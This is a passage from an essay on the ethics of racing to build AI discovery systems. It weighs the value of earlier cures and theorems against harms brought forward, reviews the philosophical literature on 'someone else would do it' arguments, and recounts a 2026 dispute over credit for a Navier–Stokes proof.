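Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, also examined how competition affects the quality of the work. They predicted how many citations each protein's structure would attract, using facts that researchers would have known at the start, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers on it. Proteins near the top when ranked by predicted citations were 60 per cent more likely to be the subject of a race than those near the bottom. Teams finished their structures more than two months faster, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations worse on objective measures of how well the model fitted the data.

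Promising proteins might simply be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that map a wide variety of proteins. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they have less reason to worry about being first. The quality of their work also fell as the proteins became more promising, but by much less. The difference between these groups and other teams suggests that competition made scientists finish the promising structures over four months sooner and lowered the quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

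A survey experiment supports this reading. Structural biologists asked to imagine that a rival was very likely said they would finish in 11 months, while those told to imagine that a rival was unlikely said 17. The group facing a likely rival also planned slightly fewer checks. The researchers put the same questions to scientists in other fields, more than 8,000 people in all, and competition shortened the planned work in every field and reduced the checks in nearly all of them.

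A rushed protein structure is hard to improve, because anyone who wants a better version has to grow new crystals and start almost from scratch. Hill and Stein give the example of a team that could spend a year producing a structure with a resolution of 2.5 ångströms (a lower number means finer detail) but rushes out one at 3.0 in six months. A second team then needs another year to reach 2.5, so the two teams spend eighteen months on what the first could have done in twelve. Hill and Stein estimate that such repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

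The delay matters as much as the money. When another team did improve on a structure, the better version came 3.1 years later on average. Designing a drug around a protein requires a structure with a resolution of roughly 2.5 ångströms or better, and about 35 per cent of the structures from ordinary laboratories in the study fall short of that. So a race that produced the first version a few months sooner may have made drug designers wait longer for one they could use.

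Haste does less harm to formal proofs, because Lean rejects an invalid step no matter how rushed the author was. Laboratory results from a discovery system have no such check.

### A cure one month sooner

If a disease kills 600,000 people a year, a cure that arrives one month sooner saves up to 50,000 lives. Malaria killed slightly more than that in 2025, an estimated 634,000 people, according to World Health Organization figures published by allAfrica (2026). Nearly three-quarters of them were children under five, so each life saved would usually mean decades of extra life.

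The words "up to" cover a good deal. A rough formula is:

*lives saved ≈ deaths per month × months by which treatment moves up × share of deaths it finally prevents*

If the cure eventually prevents 60 per cent of the deaths, finding it a month sooner saves 30,000 lives rather than 50,000. A slow roll-out does not reduce this number further, provided every stage also happens a month sooner. Even if the cure takes ten years to reach everyone who will ever get it, the same 30,000 lives are saved over those ten years.

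The middle term is about treatment, and a month gained in research may not become a month gained in treatment. A long clinical trial does not in itself reduce the gain, because a five-year trial that starts a month sooner also ends a month sooner. A yearly budget round does not reduce it on average either. A month's delay in research makes no difference eleven times out of twelve, and one time in twelve it means waiting another year, so the average delay is one month.

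A month gained by an earlier discovery is lost when there is a lasting queue at a later step. If every trial site is full, a new drug that arrives early only waits longer or delays another drug. If a factory can't make enough doses for the patients already waiting, finishing the research sooner does not produce more doses.

The first malaria vaccine, RTS,S, went through several such delays. Scientists created it in 1987, and European regulators gave it a favourable opinion in 2015, after a large trial. Pilot programmes in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi began only in 2019, and the World Health Organization recommended wider use in 2021. International agencies had 18 million doses to allocate for 2023 to 2025, which went to twelve countries, although at least 28 had expressed interest. Some of the wait was for evidence, and some for money and manufacturing. Finishing the laboratory work a month earlier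 in 1987 could easily have made no difference to when children were vaccinated.

### Theorems that can wait, and tools that cannot

Delaying a theorem with no present use by a month does very little harm. Another reader of Häggström's post gives the example of the Perron–Frobenius theorem, an early twentieth-century result about grids of numbers that Google later used to rank web pages. The reader thinks the theorem could have come fifty years later without affecting Google, but not two hundred years later. Fermat's little theorem dates from 1640, more than three centuries before it was used in public-key cryptography.

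The reader concluded that nobody can tell in advance which results are urgent. Häggström replied that researchers have to choose problems under uncertainty anyway, and should make their best guesses. The guess is easier than the reader suggests when the delay is short, because people can usually tell whether anyone is ready to use a theorem next month, even if it may be impossible to tell whether it will be useful in 2100.

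The Riemann hypothesis is a useful test case because it is famous and central to mathematics. Mathematicians have shown that many other statements are true if it is true, so they can explore its consequences without a proof. Getting the proof a month earlier would make those statements certain a month earlier. That is worth something to people who care about mathematics for its own sake, but it is hard to name anyone who would suffer from the wait.

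Finding a tool early can matter much more when many projects need it. If fifty laboratories are stuck because they lack the same measuring technique, finding it a month sooner can move all fifty forward by a month. Only projects that lack nothing else should count, and, as Bostrom says, their work has to be urgent too. Scientists had known of the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took about another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Someone who had seen this in 1995 would have brought the technique forward by many years. The largest gains from speed come from discoveries like this, which nobody else is about to make, so a builder whose rival is a month behind cannot claim gains on that scale.

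### The strongest case for hurrying

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei forecasts that powerful AI could produce the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He reasons that a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the field's progress. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as CRISPR, and the same few people often make several of them, which suggests that talent is scarcer than laboratory time. He thinks AI systems as capable as the best scientists, with millions of copies running at once, could increase the rate of these discoveries at least tenfold. Among the likely results, he lists the prevention of nearly all natural infectious disease and the elimination of most cancer.

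If he is right, even a short delay would lead to a great many deaths. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 165,000 a day. Suppose AI-driven medicine eventually prevented half of those deaths, or postponed them for many years. A one-month delay would then mean about 2.5 million deaths that could have been prevented or postponed. The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week pause delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If the medical benefits were delayed by the same amount, the toll would be between 160,000 and 250,000 deaths. Anyone who dismisses a delay as "only a few days" has to explain why those deaths do not count, or why they would not happen.

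Compounding makes each month of an earlier start more valuable, because better tools help scientists find the next ones. If research moves ten times faster than before, a world that starts a month late is always ten months of ordinary progress behind where it could have been, but it still reaches each cure only one month later.

This argument is more credible than it was in 2024 because discovery systems can now prove unsolved theorems, one of the abilities Amodei included in his description of powerful AI. But progress in mathematics does not show that biology will speed up as much. The best laboratory result described earlier, from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, was a 40 per cent cut in the cost of producing a protein.

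Amodei himself doubts that AI could produce a century of progress in a single year, because experiments on cells and animals take a fixed time and often have to follow one another. He expects a good drug to take about a year to get through trials and approval even when things go well. He also guesses that perhaps only half of the health benefits would reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. His more recent *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

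The Covid vaccines, which he cites as proof that approval can be fast, also show that most of the delay can come after a vaccine is designed. Moderna had settled the design of its vaccine by 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists released the genome of the virus. American regulators authorised it on 18 December. By then the disease was killing more than 10,000 people a day, so having the vaccine a month earlier could have saved many lives, but faster design could have saved at most two days. AI could have helped more by bringing forward the decades of basic research behind such vaccines, or by shortening the trials.

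AI drug discovery could soon lengthen the queues for clinical trials. If AI produces ten times as many promising drugs and the number of trial sites stays the same, most of the drugs will wait, and finding them a month sooner will help few patients. Amodei's best reply is that better discoveries also make the later stages easier. A drug with a large effect needs a smaller trial, and a malaria vaccine that works after one dose is much simpler to deliver than treatment for every infection. That is plausible for some diseases, but the benefit then depends on how good the discovery is, and a rival's system might find an equally good one a month later.

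Malaria is a harder case for optimists about earlier discovery, because so many of the deaths are already preventable. Santhosh (2026), in *Malaria deaths climb in 2025 as funding pressure looms, WHO says*, reports that deaths rose by about 6,000 in 2025, and that cases per 1,000 people at risk rose from 59 in 2015 to 64.2 in 2025. Bed nets and effective drugs were available throughout that decade. In *Malaria gains under pressure as disease changes and progress slows* (2026), WHO blames conflict, extreme weather, biological threats and a shortage of money. New drugs would help against growing drug resistance, one of the biological threats, and discovering them earlier could save lives quickly, but it would do little about conflict or the shortage of money.

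Some countries made large gains in the same period with tools they already had. Burkina Faso's recorded malaria deaths fell by 44 per cent, from around 3,500 in 2024 to just under 2,000 in 2025, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026), which quotes a malaria charity crediting the combined work of everyone involved in malaria control. *Malawi Records Sharp Drop in Malaria Cases* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that cases fell from 2.4 million in the first half of 2025 to 1.8 million in the first half of 2026, and officials credit bed nets and public information. Malaria varies from year to year, so better delivery may not explain all of either fall. Still, a company that wants to hurry because people are dying should be able to say which patients would be treated sooner and who would pay for the treatment. It should also count the harm from any dangers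 that the same system would bring forward by the same month.

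## Does "someone else would do it" make building it permissible?

A builder accused of bringing dangers forward can answer that a rival would have brought them a month later anyway. People have long defended other dangerous trades in this way. In July 2002 Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, said that if the country shut down its defence industry, the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* quotes the remark in order to attack it. Applied to a discovery system, the argument goes like this:

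1. If this builder does not make the system, another builder will soon make much the same one.
2. So this builder's decision makes little or no difference to the harm that the system does.
3. If a decision makes little or no difference to the harm, the harm is no reason against it.
4. So the harm is no reason for this builder to hold back.

Builders are often less sure of the first premise than they sound, because they cannot see how far their rivals have got. Even if it is true, the second premise does not follow automatically, and philosophers have disagreed about the third for fifty years.

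### The weapons scientist

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the "someone else would do it" argument in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975; published in Polish as Glover, 2003). He imagines a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover points out that the same argument would excuse hired killers and torturers, since somebody is always willing to do that work, and few people would accept it from them. Yet Glover, who writes as a consequentialist, finds the argument hard to refute, especially for those who judge acts by their results.

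His main reply is that the scientist has considered only one effect of his choice. If the scientist refuses the job, he can look for more useful work. The other applicants probably don't choose jobs for their usefulness, so whichever of them loses the job to him is less likely than he is to do something good instead. Taking the job also makes it slightly more respectable among colleagues who value his judgement, while turning it down on principle slightly discredits it and leaves him free to campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite.

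Some of these side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls, so more people sell. When a small party wins more votes, it looks less hopeless, so more people vote for it next time. Nobody can say exactly where a spiral will start or how fast it will go, but a careful consequentialist has to allow for one because it multiplies the good or the harm. A company that starts building discovery systems could start one if investors and researchers take its arrival as a sign that the work is respectable, and a well-known company that refused could start one in the other direction. Models and experiments on races give some idea of how large such effects are.

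Glover admits that side effects don't always settle the matter. Suppose the scientist has no standing in his profession, a large family to support and almost no chance of another job. His refusal would influence nobody and would greatly harm his family. Glover thinks we should accept the argument in such a case. He contrasts such people with Bertrand Russell, a philosopher so famous that his refusal could have mattered enormously.

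A leading AI company is much more like Russell than like the obscure scientist, because it has only a few competitors and they watch it closely. A junior engineer there may be more like the obscure scientist, so the excuse could be better for the engineer than for the company.

### Small harms that add up

The third premise treats a small difference as if it were none. Glover thinks people often make this mistake because they compare what they can do with the size of the whole problem. A donor may feel that a gift is pointless because the famine will go on, even though the gift saves someone's life. Similarly, a month seems short in the history of a technology, but people can die during an extra month of serious danger.

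People also ignore harms that are too small to notice. Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit takes only one bean from each bowl. The villagers lose their whole lunch again, but each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, because no villager can notice the loss of a single bean. Glover concludes that if a hundred acts like mine add up to a noticeable harm, I have done a hundredth of it. He calls this the principle of divisibility, and it applies to harms that come in degrees, such as a longer power cut, but not to elections, where an extra vote for a candidate who has already won changes nothing.

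Builders who each speed up progress slightly can together speed it up a lot. Suppose twelve companies each publish a method that brings a dangerous capability forward by a month. Each can say that a month hardly matters, but if the effects add up, the capability arrives a year early, and each company is responsible for a twelfth of that year.

*Making No Difference* (2019), a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, records a student's objection that showing each person does some harm doesn't show that anyone acts wrongly. Everyone in Los Angeles adds to the air pollution, for example, but nobody adds much. The objection may be right about ordinary drivers, but it is less convincing for a company that is one of the few leading its field.

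The case is harder when a single act seems to make no difference at all. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a thousand torturers who control an electric shock machine. Each turns the dial up by one notch, which increases the current too little for the victim to feel the change, but by the last notch he is in agony. Parfit suggests that an act which harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He applies the same reasoning to benefits. If ten thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men, each pint gives each man only about a drop, but together the donors relieve the men's pain.

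In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky asks what makes an act part of a set of acts that together cause harm. A torturer who turned the dial by one notch can say that because his notch changed nothing, he was not one of those who caused the pain, and Parfit's principle does not explain why he is wrong.

One possible explanation is that the torturers share a project. The philosopher Christopher Kutz holds that people who mean to do their part in a joint project are all accountable for what comes of it. If two friends have a picnic and one ruins a flower bed with the blanket while the other is fetching the drinks, both may owe the gardener an apology. But, as Nefsky notes, the friend who fetched the drinks did nothing wrong, so someone can be accountable in this sense without having acted wrongly. Rival AI companies also don't have a joint project, since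 each wants to beat the others, and are more like drivers who warm the climate without intending to do anything together.

Nefsky also doubts that fairness can explain why someone should act when their act seems to make no difference. She imagines a group pushing a car uphill, including a man called Small who has the muscles of a two-year-old. His pushing doesn't help at all, so it would be odd to call it his fair share of the work. She still thinks people in such cases have a reason to act, but that philosophers must first explain how one person's act can help.

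Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, offers an explanation for many cases. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time he sells 25. Most purchases change nothing, but a shopper who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 birds. The expected effect of buying one chicken is therefore one more chicken raised and killed. Kagan adds that, strictly, the effect of a purchase depends on the day's total. If 67 people buy chickens, the butcher would still have ordered 50 had any one of them stayed at home.

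He makes a similar argument about the torturers. The victim says he is in no pain when the machine is off and in pain at the highest setting. His answer must change at some notch, so at least one turn of the dial makes a difference he can feel, and no torturer can be sure that his own turn wasn't the one.

A company deciding whether to join a pause may face the same sort of gamble. Suppose the pause will hold only if enough companies join, and the company sees a 10 per cent chance that its decision will determine whether the pause holds. If a successful pause would delay a danger by three years, joining would delay it by 3.6 months on average. The company can't dismiss that expected delay by saying that its decision will probably make no difference.

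Kagan does accept the excuse when the person is certain that his act will make no difference. If the shopper learned that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens that day, his own purchase would not affect the order. Kagan then sees no consequentialist objection to buying the chicken, apart from the risk of encouraging others. A builder who knew that a rival would release an identical system tomorrow would be in much the same position, but real builders don't have such precise knowledge of their rivals.

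### George and the zealous chemist

*Against Utilitarianism*, in which the philosopher Bernard Williams criticizes judging acts only by their results, describes a chemist, George, who needs a job. His wife has to work, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory researching chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man replies that the laboratory will still exist if George refuses, and that the job will go to a chemist without such scruples, who will probably push the research "with greater zeal".

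A cautious AI company can likewise argue that these systems are coming, and that careless people will build them if careful people don't. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that its mission is to ensure that transformative AI helps people and society flourish, and that it pursues this mission "by building frontier systems". The statement doesn't mention rivals, but the older chemist's argument is a natural way to defend it.

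The two cases differ because the laboratory has only one job, so if George takes it, the zealous chemist does not get it. A company that joins a race does not displace its careless rival, which keeps working and now has one more competitor to beat. The company therefore needs a further claim that George's case does not support, for instance that it will draw customers and staff away from the rival, or that it will finish first and use its lead well.

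Williams thinks George has a strong reason to refuse. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) separates two of his objections to utilitarianism, the view that we should always do whatever produces the most well-being. He objects that utilitarianism makes people responsible for too much, including what others do, and that it is incompatible with integrity, by which he means living by one's deepest commitments. If George has to drop his opposition to chemical weapons whenever someone more zealous is available, other people's plans determine what he does with his life.

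If Williams is right, the third premise is false, because the harm can give someone a reason not to take part even if taking part would not increase it. The bomb project carried on without Rotblat, but on this view he could still have had a good reason to leave.

The appeal to integrity does not show that taking such a job is always wrong. In another of Williams's examples, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but offer to free the others if a visitor called Jim shoots one of them. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, but objected that utilitarians find the decision too easy. Integrity can therefore be outweighed, and it depends on what a person already believes. An AI researcher who has never objected to discovery systems does not betray a commitment by building one. The appeal applies to the people who work at a company but not to the company itself, which has no life of its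 own to live by its commitments.

Glover is less sympathetic. He compares Williams's view with a line from Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the Soviet dissident, who said that a lie may come into the world but not through him. Glover worries that people who avoid doing wrong themselves may leave others to suffer for it. He recalls a story from Dostoevsky in which an angel is pulling a wicked old woman out of a lake of fire with an onion she once gave to a beggar. Other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them away because it is her onion, and the onion breaks.

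Glover also thinks we confuse judging an act with judging a person. We can admire a man who can't bring himself to shoot and still think he should have shot. But Glover grants that refusals can do good that nobody can measure. He writes that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less".

George might instead take the job and do it badly. In a similar case from the Online Ethics Center, Gerald could work in the pesticide industry, and Bob suggests that Gerald's ineffective work might be better than someone else's effective work. Glover doubts that people can keep up such a deception without becoming dishonest in the rest of their lives. The plan is even less useful to an AI company that wants to influence its field by staying at the front, because working slowly would make it fall behind.

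### MacAskill's defence

The philosopher William MacAskill gives the fullest defence of replaceability in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). He begins with jobs that do good. Suppose Sophie would save ten lives a week as a charity worker, and the person who would otherwise get the job would save nine. By taking it, she saves one extra life a week. She might do more good by taking a well-paid job and giving away most of her salary, because the person she displaced there would probably have given very little.

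He then applies the same reasoning to harmful work. Sophie could become an engineer at a petrochemical company and donate much of her pay. If she didn't take the job, someone else would, and they would cause at least as much carbon dioxide to be released, so her decision helps the people she donates to and leaves nobody worse off. MacAskill says the world's poorest people would want her to take the job if they knew the facts. He does not extend this reasoning to working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard, where he thinks the moral objections are much stronger.

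Taking a job may change who is harmed, as when a trader who speculates on wheat hurts different people from those her replacement would have hurt. In such cases MacAskill sets stricter conditions. The harm must be a side effect and not her aim, and she must either do less harm than her replacement or produce a benefit much larger than the harm. Saving 101 people would not be a large enough benefit if 100 others died as a result.

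The builder of a discovery system has to meet this stricter test. If the system arrives a month early and criminals use it during that month, some of their victims might otherwise have escaped harm. Those people are worse off because the builder went ahead, so the builder can't claim that nobody lost anything.

The builder also needs a benefit like Sophie's donations, which justify her job because her replacement would not have made them. A theorem or drug that a rival would find a month later is much more replaceable than those donations. The builder could point to a benefit that the rival would not have provided, such as free access for malaria researchers, but it would have to show that the rival would have refused to provide it.

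MacAskill has two replies to the worry about integrity. Many people have no deep commitment against the job in question, and others have one that rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner may hate the idea of working for an oil company, but if taking the job and donating the salary would do more for the climate, her deeper commitment is a reason to take it. His example is Friedrich Engels, who worked in a job he hated at a capitalist firm to pay for Karl Marx's research.

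He answers the worry about harm with the example of Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and spent the money on saving 1,200 Jews. Schindler is a good counterexample to the claim that working for an evil organisation is always wrong, but he deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than a replacement would have. His case therefore supports a builder who makes the dangerous part of the work slower or safer, but not one who does the same work as fast as possible.

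MacAskill also accepts that people who take a lucrative job for good reasons may come to think like their colleagues and keep the money they meant to give away. He suggests that they announce their plans publicly, or even sign a legally binding deed to give. A cautious company could likewise abandon its caution once it has investors to satisfy, and a promise it can drop whenever it likes offers little protection.

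### The gap that a replacement leaves

Comparing a worker with one replacement leaves out what the replacement would otherwise have been doing. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the Iteration Effect. Whoever fills a job leaves another one empty, which someone else then fills, and so on down a chain. To find the difference a decision makes, we have to add up the changes at every step.

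This weakens the older chemist's advice to George. If George takes the job, the zealous chemist still needs work and may pursue it just as zealously at another weapons laboratory. If George refuses, the zealous chemist takes the job and gives up some other post, and what is lost depends on who fills that other post.

Discovery systems leave gaps of this kind too. When one company proves a theorem first, its rival can turn its agents to the next problem. The first company has then brought forward its own theorem by a few weeks and also freed the rival's computing power to produce another result sooner. That result may be a better vaccine or a way to break encryption, so this effect can add to the harm as well as to the good.

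Benjamin Todd nevertheless argued in his thesis that the job-related consequences usually settle which career is ethically preferable. He helped found the careers charity 80,000 Hours the same year. An early post on its site, *The replaceability effect*, applied replaceability to investment banking. In 2015 he published a correction and apology there, *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*.

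The correction describes two mistakes readers had made. Some had decided they could ignore the harm a job does because someone else would take the job, and others had decided for the same reason that a job at a good charity was hardly worth taking. Replaceability shows only that a person's true effect is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller. Even if the true effect is half as large, a person in a very harmful job may still do a great deal of harm. Employers also often leave a skilled job empty because they can't find a suitable substitute, and the best candidate may be much better than the next.

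80,000 Hours adds that if a hitman is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong to shoot the victim just before he does. This is a counterexample to the third premise. The victim loses only a few moments of life, but hardly anyone would deny that the killer did something seriously wrong. The case for condemning a builder is weaker, because the killer intends a death, whereas the builder usually creates a risk that other people will misuse the system. So the fact that a harm would soon happen anyway doesn't always excuse causing it, but it doesn't follow that building a risky system is as bad as shooting someone.

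### Blame and credit shrink together

If a builder's share of the harm is small because a rival was close behind, so is its share of the benefit. The difference a builder makes is roughly the system's monthly harm and benefit multiplied by the number of months until a rival would have built it. Suppose a system prevents 10,000 deaths a month through new treatments and causes 2,000 through misuse. If the nearest rival is three months behind, the first builder prevents 30,000 deaths and causes 6,000. If the rival is one month behind, the figures are 10,000 and 2,000. In both cases, the builder prevents five deaths for each one it causes.

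Now suppose the treatments prevent only 2,000 deaths a month and misuse causes 10,000. Building then causes a net 8,000 deaths if a rival is one month behind, and about 270 if the rival is one day behind. A shorter delay reduces the harm, but building still causes more deaths than it prevents, however short the delay.

A company that promises to cure diseases but says the dangers were coming anyway is counting benefits and harms differently. It credits itself with the full value of the cures, as if nobody else would have found them, but counts only a month's worth of the harm, as if others would have caused the rest. Its critics make the opposite mistake if they blame it for all the harm but dismiss its discoveries because a rival would have made them.

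The company might reply that credit doesn't depend on making a difference. Mathematicians admire whoever proves a famous conjecture, even if someone else was a day away. That is reasonable, but then the company should also accept full blame for any harm it causes, even if someone else would have caused it. Butterflies and Wheels gives the example of a group of young men who come across an old person alone, and one of them is determined that somebody should rob him. If another member of the group commits the robbery, he is still to blame, even though his friend would have done it otherwise.

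Dividing the total equally among everyone involved doesn't help either. Kagan considers five people who together save 25 lives when four of them would have been enough. If each claims five lives, any one of them could use that claim to justify joining the group instead of saving a different person, who then dies, even though the other four would have saved all 25 anyway. Equal shares are reliable only when they match the difference each person makes, as they do for Glover's bandits, who each take a hundred beans.

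Building a system before a rival does can bring its benefits and harms forward by different amounts. Suppose a rival will have a system capable of designing toxins in one month, but would not use it to study malaria for two years. The first builder then adds two years of malaria research and only one month of danger. A builder can legitimately make this argument but needs evidence for it, and in other cases building first could bring the harm forward by more than the benefit.

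Many people also think that causing a harm is worse than providing an equal benefit is good, which is why MacAskill would not cause 100 deaths to save 101 lives. On that view, it may be wrong to build a system that prevents slightly more deaths than it causes, whether a rival would build it a month later or a year later, because the ratio of deaths caused to deaths prevented is the same in both cases.

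### When every builder says it

Suppose three companies are a month apart in building such a system, and nobody else could build it for another five years. If only the leader stopped, the world would get the system a month later. If only one of the others stopped, there would be no delay. If all three stopped, the delay would be five years. Each company can truthfully say that someone else would soon build the system anyway, but the three as a group can't, because together they bring its benefits and dangers forward by five years.

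Their reasoning is also circular. The leader and the second company each build the system because the other will, and by building it, each makes the other's excuse true.

Glover, following an argument by the philosopher David Lyons, thinks that asking what would happen if everybody did the same doesn't refute a scientist who takes a job researching chemical weapons because an equally able scientist would otherwise take it. To be fair to this scientist, we have to ask what would happen if every scientist took such a job under that same condition, rather than if all scientists worked on chemical weapons. Much the same research would get done, which is what we would have found by looking at one scientist's choice.

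The test can give terrible advice if we ignore what other people will do. Glover imagines a country in a nuclear stand-off that disarms because it would be good if every country did. If it disarms alone, its enemies may destroy it. A builder can likewise reply that it chooses only for itself, and that a careful company that stops alone may leave the field to careless ones. That is a good reply as long as the builder's choice doesn't influence what the other companies do.

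Even then, the reply gives the builder no reason to oppose an agreement. A government that can restrain all three companies has to consider the five years, and so do the companies if they negotiate together. If a company builds a system it thinks harmful only because the others will, it should want somebody to stop them all. If it lobbies against an enforceable agreement that would do so, it makes the others more likely to build the system, which is its own excuse for building.

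Fairness matters once some companies have started to hold back. Nefsky discusses Garrett Cullity's view that people who share a duty act unfairly if they leave others to carry it out. If two of the three companies have sacrificed something by pausing, the third takes advantage of them by going ahead. But Cullity accepts that people can take advantage of others in this way only after those others have begun to do their part. His view therefore gives a company little reason to be the first to stop.

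Glover ends with the worry that if people used this excuse openly, many would wrongly decide that their refusal would make no difference, because most of us tend to favour ourselves. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) describes his solution, which is that people should sometimes keep the argument secret even when it is sound.

A large AI company can hardly follow this advice, because it has to explain itself to its staff, its investors and the public. Once it announces that it will build because its rivals will, the rivals know that it does not intend to stop, and each has a better reason to say the same.

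## What do researchers lose when a machine gets there first?

AI companies also overtake people who don't want to build AI. When OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, it got ahead of several mathematicians who had spent years on the same approach. Many of their colleagues felt that the field had lost something, despite gaining a famous theorem.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

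Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had been taking an unusual approach to the problem. Its official statement allows an outside force to push the fluid. According to Scientific American, most experts leave this force out because they assume that a flow will break down with it only if it would also break down without it. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa thought they could use the force to cause the breakdown.

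Terence Tao (2026), a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, explains that the method starts with a flow and adds a small, rapidly varying correction. The slower part of the flow amplifies this correction until the correction dominates, and then the mathematician adds the next one. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa made this work for simpler equations, but only with forces too rough for the prize problem, which requires a smooth force. They worked without AI, and Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, quotes Córdoba as calling their work "pencil and paper".

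About a year before the dispute, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge took up this approach with help from several language models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Alpöge worked at Anthropic, but Buckmaster calls the project a personal collaboration that involved neither man's employer. On 15 August 2026 they proved that a smooth force can make a flow break down under the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. The proof passed verification in Lean a week later. Buckmaster says the first version the models wrote was horrendous to read, so the two men worked to understand it and rewrite it for other people.

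OpenAI later realised that the rumour it heard on 1 September was about these two. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was curious whether its own model could solve such a problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof that flows stay smooth and others for a proof that they can break down, along with some easier problems. About 100 agents took 50 hours to show that an Euler flow can break down with no outside force, a different result from Buckmaster and Alpöge's. OpenAI then moved agents over from the other prize problems and used Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups. By 6 September it had a checked proof that a smooth force can make a Navier–Stokes flow break down.

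That day OpenAI contacted the two mathematicians, and the accounts of what followed conflict. In his account, published on 7 September, Buckmaster says OpenAI first suggested that he and Alpöge post their Euler result and that OpenAI post its own proof a day later. It then suggested that he alone write a paper presenting OpenAI's proof. He declined both. He says that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship, and asked why Buckmaster would ruin his career by going public. He also says OpenAI told him its model had needed very little human help, but that he learned during the call that a whole team had been at work. He accuses nobody of copying, and says he does not know whether OpenAI used his data.

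Bubeck replied the next day. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, he denies ever asking to take Alpöge's name off the pair's own work. He says they were discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, with Buckmaster as lead author, and he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career and says he withdrew it immediately. He also says the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models, which would make their project less independent than Buckmaster suggests.

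OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. The company thinks de-identified data from the pair's use of its products probably did not help to improve its models, but it cannot rule this out. TNW lists facts that would settle the matter, including which products and plans the two men used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and what the agents' logs contain. Without those facts, nobody outside the company can tell whether the drafts made any difference.

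Buckmaster and Alpöge released their papers on the night of 7 September, a few hours before OpenAI's announcement. Tao wrote that outside events had made them publish far earlier than they had planned. Buckmaster apologised for the writing and called the Euler paper "AI slop".

Quanta Magazine reports that both teams had relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, who wrote the official description of the problem, told the magazine that he was thrilled by the solution and that the two mathematicians were the heroes of the story.

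### What a few days were worth

Few people outside mathematics were waiting for the answer. On 3 September, before OpenAI had finished, Tao (2026) wrote that engineers already simulate fluids routinely and know how far they can trust the results. A proof that the equations can break down would interest them but would not radically change how anyone forecasts the weather.

When OpenAI contacted Buckmaster and Alpöge, it believed that they had solved Navier–Stokes too, in which case its own proof would have brought the theorem forward by a few days at most. But they had solved only the Euler problem. Buckmaster thought they also had a proof for a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity, which suggests they were getting close, but they might still have needed months or years. So OpenAI may have brought the theorem forward by much more than it expected. People who care about mathematics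 for its own sake, like Fefferman, gained most from getting it sooner.

OpenAI gained an impressive demonstration of its new model. It says it published to inform the world about the pace of AI progress, and governments and scientists need to know what such models can do. But it could have announced that it had a checked proof and withheld the details for a month while the pair finished their papers. It can hardly claim it needed to protect its priority, because Bubeck's first message to Alpöge offered the academic credit to him and Buckmaster, and OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. In its defence, rumours were already spreading, and it offered to coordinate the release.

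Readers lost time because of the hurry. Suppose Buckmaster and Alpöge each needed six more weeks to make their papers clear, and a hundred specialists each lose a week because the papers are unclear. Twelve weeks of work by the pair would have saved their readers a hundred weeks.

### Good problems can run out

Tao is more worried about what happens to a field when machines solve its best problems quickly. Anyone can invent an open problem, such as finding the $10^{10^{10}}$th digit of pi, but people would learn nothing from solving most of them. A good problem connects with other questions and is just hard enough to make people develop new methods. Tao (2026) compares mathematics to a country surrounded by ocean that runs short of drinking water. He thinks people are now using up the good problems without replacing them.

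His example was the Navier–Stokes problem. He had hoped that mathematicians would use AI both to solve it and to prepare the next round of progress. He feared that a mostly machine-made solution would answer the question but spoil it as a source of further advances. Once the answer is known, mathematicians have less reason to develop the methods they would have needed to find it.

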